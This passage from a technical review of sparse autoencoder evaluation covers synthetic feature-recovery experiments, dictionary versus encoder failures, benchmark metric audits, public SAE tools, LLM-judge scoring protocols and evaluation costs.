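Bricken and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with a randomized copy of their one-layer model. An SAE trained on that copy also found many single-token features, but they could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training gives the model richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Heap and colleagues also allow that SAEs may find more in a trained model than in a random one. The high average scores show that many features are easy to explain, but those features need not represent anything the model learned.

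### Recovering known directions

Synthetic data allows a more direct test. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as generating features. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 of these features with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a generating feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

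They tried two versions of the data. In one, every generating feature had the same probability of being active, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, which better resembles real SAEs, where many features are rare.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
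| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When features varied in frequency, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reveal that most of the dictionary was wrong. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. Given the probabilities used in the experiment, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while representing few of the directions correctly.

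Because the frequencies were equal, they cannot explain the failures. The three unsuccessful types of autoencoder still explained about 67% of the variance, and TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average.

This does not make TopK the best choice for language models. In a separate experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, with 128 generating features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features per activation but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows how many features to keep for a real model. On Gemma, TopK's frozen baselines came about as close to the fully trained SAE as those of other SAE types.

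### A poor dictionary or a poor encoder

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder computes the wrong code. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both are active with a strength of 1, so the activation is (1.6, 0.8). If the SAE has the right dictionary but uses the same directions as encoder rows, without biases, it computes a strength of 1.6 for each feature. This is an encoder error, and searching for the best code would give the correct strengths. If the dictionary instead contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the search gives the code (1.6, 0.8). This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the dictionary's second direction is wrong, and changing the encoder cannot fix it.

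Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues used this distinction in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (March 2026) to find out which part fails. They trained SAEs on synthetic data, then replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each activation. They measured the correlation between the resulting codes and the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Dictionary | How the code is computed | Correlation with true codes |
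|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by alternating between FISTA and updates to the dictionary | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| The true directions | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

Replacing the dictionary helped, whereas replacing the encoder made little difference. The high correlation with the true directions shows that the task was solvable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the main bottleneck.

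The encoders also selected mostly wrong features. When the data had 5,000 generating features, with 10 active at a time, ReLU SAEs activated about 120 features, of which only about one was correct. TopK SAEs activated the right number, but only 3% of the features they selected were correct. Fixing the encoder alone would not have been enough, because the decoder directions were also far from the true ones.

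TopK was an exception on the smaller problem with 100 generating features. Its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.87 using them, but only 49% of the features its encoder activated were correct. The encoder was the weaker part here, so the best remedy may depend on the type of SAE and the size of the problem.

The alternative method does not yet solve the problem for large dictionaries. With 10,000 generating features, its correlation fell to about 0.3. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, probes using its codes classified text with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the original activations. The method differs from the TopK SAE in both its dictionary and its encoder, so this comparison cannot show which one caused the difference in accuracy.

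### Whether synthetic data resembles a language model

The synthetic data in these experiments is much simpler than language. Korznikov and colleagues generated it from features that are all independent of one another, whereas a language model's concepts are correlated and often imply one another. They reply that correlations would only make recovery harder, so SAEs that fail to recover independent features are unlikely to recover correlated ones.

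Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make a similar argument for their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, which builds activations as sums of single directions, as SAEs assume. They argue that a type of SAE that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Success would be much weaker evidence about real models, since they may also represent concepts in other ways.

This argument works only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other respects. The data from Korznikov and colleagues may be unusually crowded. If k of m known directions are active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that FISTA recovers the code reliably once the number of dimensions exceeds roughly

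2k ln(m / k).

For 20 active directions out of 3,200, this gives about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the data had. If Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 concepts with 160 active at a time, like the SAEs trained on it, the rule would give about 1,960 dimensions, fewer than the 2,304 it has. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the real numbers for Gemma and the rule concerns codes rather than dictionaries. TopK recovered the directions almost perfectly when their frequencies were equal, so crowding did not make them impossible to find. But poor recovery in such crowded data is weaker evidence about language models than it first appears.

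SynthSAEBench is less crowded and more realistic. It has 16,384 generating features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, so the same rule gives about 420 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and most belong to trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if a more general one, such as "dog", is too. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 features, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer features than the model has concepts.

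On their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found several patterns that also occur in SAEs for language models. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed well without recovering the right features. They seem to rely on accidental overlaps between directions. These similarities make the benchmark more credible, but the patterns could have different causes in a language model.

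Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. TopK recovered features best, with an average similarity of 0.64 at an L0 of 20, while Matryoshka was worst at 0.31. The two studies used different training settings and measured recovery differently. One averaged over pairs of SAE features and generating features, and the other averaged over the generating features. Both found that an SAE can reconstruct well but recover features poorly, but it is unclear from this evidence which type recovers features best.

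One compromise is to use a real model for which the correct concepts are partly known. Makelov and colleagues did this by computing a dictionary of known concepts from GPT-2's activations. Their method avoids artificial activations but covers only one narrow task.

### Testing the benchmark scores

With known features, researchers can also test a score instead of an SAE. A useful score should be higher for SAEs that recover more of the generating features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench data and adapted three of SAEBench's measures to it: sparse probing, SCR and TPP. SCR failed in some settings, where removing many features made SAEs with better dictionaries score lower.

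A second test checked whether scores for Gemma 2 2B SAEs improved during training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. With only 10 removed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs. These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench measures on which they did best.

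The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Even with this measure, similar SAEs were hard to tell apart. When Chanin compared four variants of Matryoshka SAEs, the best-scoring variant on several other measures was different for each training seed.

Chanin could not check autointerpretability or RAVEL in this way. Synthetic activations come with no text for an explainer to read and no language model to edit, so nobody can compare scores on either measure with the recovery of known features. Both measures still require frozen baselines and other null tests on real models.

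## The models, data, software and people an evaluation needs

An evaluation with repeated draws, shuffled explanations and frozen baselines takes much more than an SAE and a language model to judge it. To measure the interpretability of one SAE, a researcher needs the following, roughly in order of use:

| What | Why |
|---|---|
| Access to the language model's activations | They are the encoder's input, and steering requires writing changed activations back into the model |
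| The SAE's weights and settings | The weights determine when features are active, and the settings give the layer and the part of it that the SAE was trained on |
| A text corpus | Activations exist only for text that the model has read |
| Stored activating passages | Explanations and tests both need examples of each feature at work |
| An explainer and a scorer | People cannot write and test thousands of explanations |
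| Labelled datasets | They show whether the SAE has features for particular concepts |
| Control SAEs | They show what score is possible with little or no learning |
| Human raters | They show whether the scorer's judgments match those of people |

The corpus has to be large because many features are rare. *SAEBench* uses 2 million tokens for its explanation test. A feature that is active on 0.001% of those tokens appears only about 20 times, possibly in just a few documents.

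Storing the feature strengths avoids running the language model again for every feature, but this is practical only if the software leaves out the zeros. For 10 million tokens and an SAE with 65,536 features, storing every strength in two bytes would take 1.3 terabytes. With an L0 of 50, storing only the active features takes about 4 gigabytes, at eight bytes for each pair of feature number and strength.

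The 35 probing tasks in *SAEBench* use labelled texts from five collections: professional biographies, product reviews, European Parliament texts, computer code and news. Each task uses 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. The language model must also be capable enough for the task. Gemma 2 2B, for example, did well enough on only one of the existing test sets for unlearning.

Control SAEs usually require new training runs. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an SAE with 16,384 features on 100 million tokens took 7.9 hours on one GPU, using Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. At that rate, training the three frozen baselines described in the previous section with three seeds each would take about 71 hours. The actual time should be shorter, because the *ScopeSAE* method needs an extra pass through the language model that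 ordinary SAEs don't.

### Public weights and software

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on December 19, is a collection of SAE weights for Google's Gemma 3 models. It covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of sizes and L0 values, with up to a million features for the residual stream. In *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, its guide to the SAEs for one of the models, Google recommends about 65,000 or 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

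The license allows anyone to reuse the weights with credit, but the collection lacks some of what an evaluation needs. It has no frozen baselines, and where a group of SAEs has extra seeds, they cover only one combination of size and L0. It also omits the training text, which came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, so an outsider's corpus will differ from it. The SAEs for instruction-tuned models began as copies of the pretrained models' SAEs and were then trained further on chats, so a feature that appears in both versions does not count as two independent discoveries.

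*SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) is a Python library for loading, analyzing and training SAEs. It also provides tutorials on training SAEs and testing them on synthetic data. A single command loads Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and returns their weights, settings and sparsity data, but no explanations. To train a new SAE, the user chooses a language model, a dataset, a number of tokens and a hook (*Training SAEs*). A hook is a named point inside the model where software can read or replace activations.

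Another open-source library, dictionary_learning, provides code for training SAEs. The *SAEBench* researchers trained their SAEs with it but had to write the evaluation code themselves. Researchers can generate and score explanations with delphi, the software from Paulo and colleagues. Users must supply the explainer and scorer, and they should first remove the position cue that Chen found in delphi's fuzzing tests.

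Neuronpedia has ready-made explanations of Gemma Scope 2 features, which users can search on its *gemma-3-27b* page, where they can also view individual features. The site also offers steering, SAE evaluations, data exports and an API. Chopra used the API to download explanations for the features most affected by fine-tuning, then had GPT-5.4-mini sort the features into seven groups, such as safety, code and reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini saw only the explanations, so an incorrect one could put a feature in the wrong group. The site's stored fuzzing scores are a poor way to catch incorrect explanations, since Chen could match or beat many of the scores without reading the explanations.

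The code for *SAEBench* runs all eight of its tests in about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, using one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Setup takes another 152 minutes, but later SAEs can reuse the results. RAVEL is the slowest test, at 45 minutes per SAE, while the explanation test takes 9 minutes. The benchmark includes principal component analysis as a baseline but no SAEs with frozen random parts, so users have to train those themselves.

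### Three papers, three protocols

Researchers share software but have not settled on one definition of an interpretability score. Three papers from 2026 each introduce a new kind of SAE and measure how interpretable its features are. Zeng and colleagues train on activations from whichever layer matters most for predicting each next token. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) trains chunk-level SAEs, which encode the average activation of a passage instead of each token's activation. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues) adds a penalty intended to reduce splitting and absorption.

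| | ScopeSAE | Chunk-level SAEs | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language model | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Features tested per SAE | 100 | 1,000 | 128 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| Judge's task | Grade how well the activating passages fit one pattern | Pick the active passages from the explanation | Pick the active passages from the explanation |
| Passages for testing the explanation | None | 4 active, 4 inactive | 15 new passages |
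| Score | Average grade from 1 to 5 | Harmonic mean of two success rates, out of 100 | Share of correct predictions |

The same mistake can produce quite different scores on three tests. Suppose the explanation "mentions of lighthouses" fits every passage except a page from a keeper's diary, which also activates the feature. The ScopeSAE rubric gives a 4 for a clear pattern with one or two exceptions. In the chunk-level test, the judge accepts three of the four active passages and rejects all four inactive ones, so the score is 100 × 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or about 86. In the C2R test, the judge gets 14 of 15 passages right, for a score of 0.93. The scores expected by chance also differ, with a coin toss for each passage averaging about 43 in the chunk-level test and 0.5 in the C2R test.

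The ScopeSAE grade is the least demanding of the three. GPT-4o receives only passages that activate the feature, so its grade can't account for the same pattern occurring in text where the feature is inactive. The 100 features also come only from those with a strength above 15 and at least four active passages. These made up 32% of the dictionary for ScopeSAE and 18% for a TopK SAE, so the SAEs' average grades of 4.44 and 4.15 leave out most of each dictionary. The strength threshold also favors SAEs that use larger strengths, whatever their features mean.

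Human raters and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 91 of 100 features and never differed by more than two points. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubric as people do. However, it doesn't show that the grades predict when features are active, because neither the people nor GPT-4o had to make such predictions.

The chunk-level test uses more features and includes inactive passages, but its instructions may favor the new SAEs. Wang and colleagues tell the explainer to describe a topic, style or purpose and not to look for a trigger word, and they give the scorer a similar instruction. If a feature responds to a single word, these instructions rule out the correct explanation. Ordinary SAEs have many such features, so the wording of the prompts could cause part of any gap between their scores and those of the new SAEs.

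Jin and colleagues gave the explainer 15 passages that activate each feature, then tested the explanation on 15 new passages. To check GPT-5-mini, three people did both steps for 30 features, each writing their own explanations and making 450 predictions. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a correlation of only 0.74.

The two figures are compatible because most features scored high. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. Each disagreement can change a feature's score by 1/15, or 0.067, which is enough to reorder features with nearly equal scores. The evidence therefore supports using GPT-5-mini to estimate average scores more than to rank individual features.

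Even average scores don't distinguish some SAEs. In the main comparison, a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.921 without the new penalty and 0.924 with it, but over five seeds both versions averaged 0.931. These results support Jin and colleagues' claim that the penalty does not harm interpretability, but they don't suggest that it made features easier to explain.

### A budget for 1,000 features

Suppose a researcher wants detection scores for 1,000 features of one SAE. The following estimate rests on these assumptions:

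- Each passage has 64 tokens, or about 48 words.
- The explainer makes one call per feature. It reads 300 tokens of instructions and 20 activating passages and writes 30 tokens, for a total of about 1,600.
- The scorer judges 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature, ten at a time. Each call uses 200 tokens of instructions, the explanation, ten passages and a 30-token answer, or about 900 tokens.
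- Each new draw uses new passages and a new explanation.
- The control with shuffled explanations repeats every scorer call.
- Three frozen baselines go through the same tests as the SAE, with one seed each.
- The explainer and scorer answer directly, without writing out any reasoning.

| Evaluation | Explainer calls | Scorer calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 million |
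| Five draws | 5,000 | 50,000 | 53 million |
| Five draws with shuffled explanations | 5,000 | 100,000 | 98 million |
| The same, with three frozen baselines | 20,000 | 400,000 | 392 million |

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the cost rises from about $11 to $392. A smaller test that judges 14 passages of 128 tokens in one call, as in *SAEBench*, takes 1,000 scorer calls and about 2 million tokens for one draw, which would cost about $2. Because it uses so few passages, it is better suited to estimating averages over many features than to scoring individual ones.

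Finding enough passages may be harder than paying for the calls. Each draw needs 70 activating passages per feature, 20 for the explainer and 50 for the scorer, so five draws without overlap need 350. A corpus of 10 million tokens probably has enough for a feature active on 0.01% of tokens. A feature one-tenth as common has about 100 active tokens, enough for at most one draw. The researcher must then use a larger corpus, reuse passages or leave out the rarest features.

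Human judgment takes far more time. Suppose a rater reads 15 activating passages, writes an explanation and judges 15 more passages. At 200 words a minute, reading takes about 7 minutes, and writing and deciding might take another 3. One rater would then need about 167 hours for 1,000 features, and having three raters judge every feature would take about 500 hours in total.

A sample of features is enough to check the scorer, but a very small sample gives an imprecise result. Three raters could judge 30 features in a combined 15 hours, or 100 features in 50 hours. If the correlation between one rater and the scorer is 0.74, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.52 to 0.87 with 30 features and 0.64 to 0.82 with 100. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the larger check would cost $1,000, more than all the model calls in the table.

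### What outsiders cannot measure in closed models

Outsiders can't run this evaluation on a closed model. If a company offers its model only through an app or an API, users get text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. The encoder needs activations as input, so publishing the SAE's weights alone would not help. Outsiders also can't measure reconstruction, steer features, train control SAEs or check whether another seed finds the same features. For example, only Anthropic can repeat the measurements on the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Others can apply the same method to an open model, but this tests the method, not Anthropic's dictionary.

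A company could allow some tests without releasing its model. If it published a random sample of passages with their feature strengths, outsiders could write and score their own explanations. A sample chosen by the company would be less useful because it could leave out cases where an explanation is wrong. To test new text, such as a French translation of a passage that activates a feature, outsiders would need an interface that returns feature strengths for any text. For steering tests, they would also need permission to change those strengths while the model runs.

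A closed explainer or scorer causes a smaller problem, because anyone can pay to use it. But its owner can change or withdraw it, which could make the scores impossible to reproduce. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of GPT-5-mini. When they repeated the scoring with GPT-5, the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 for the five kinds of SAE. Researchers can also save every prompt and answer so that others can check the original judgments, or use an open scorer whose weights anyone can keep.
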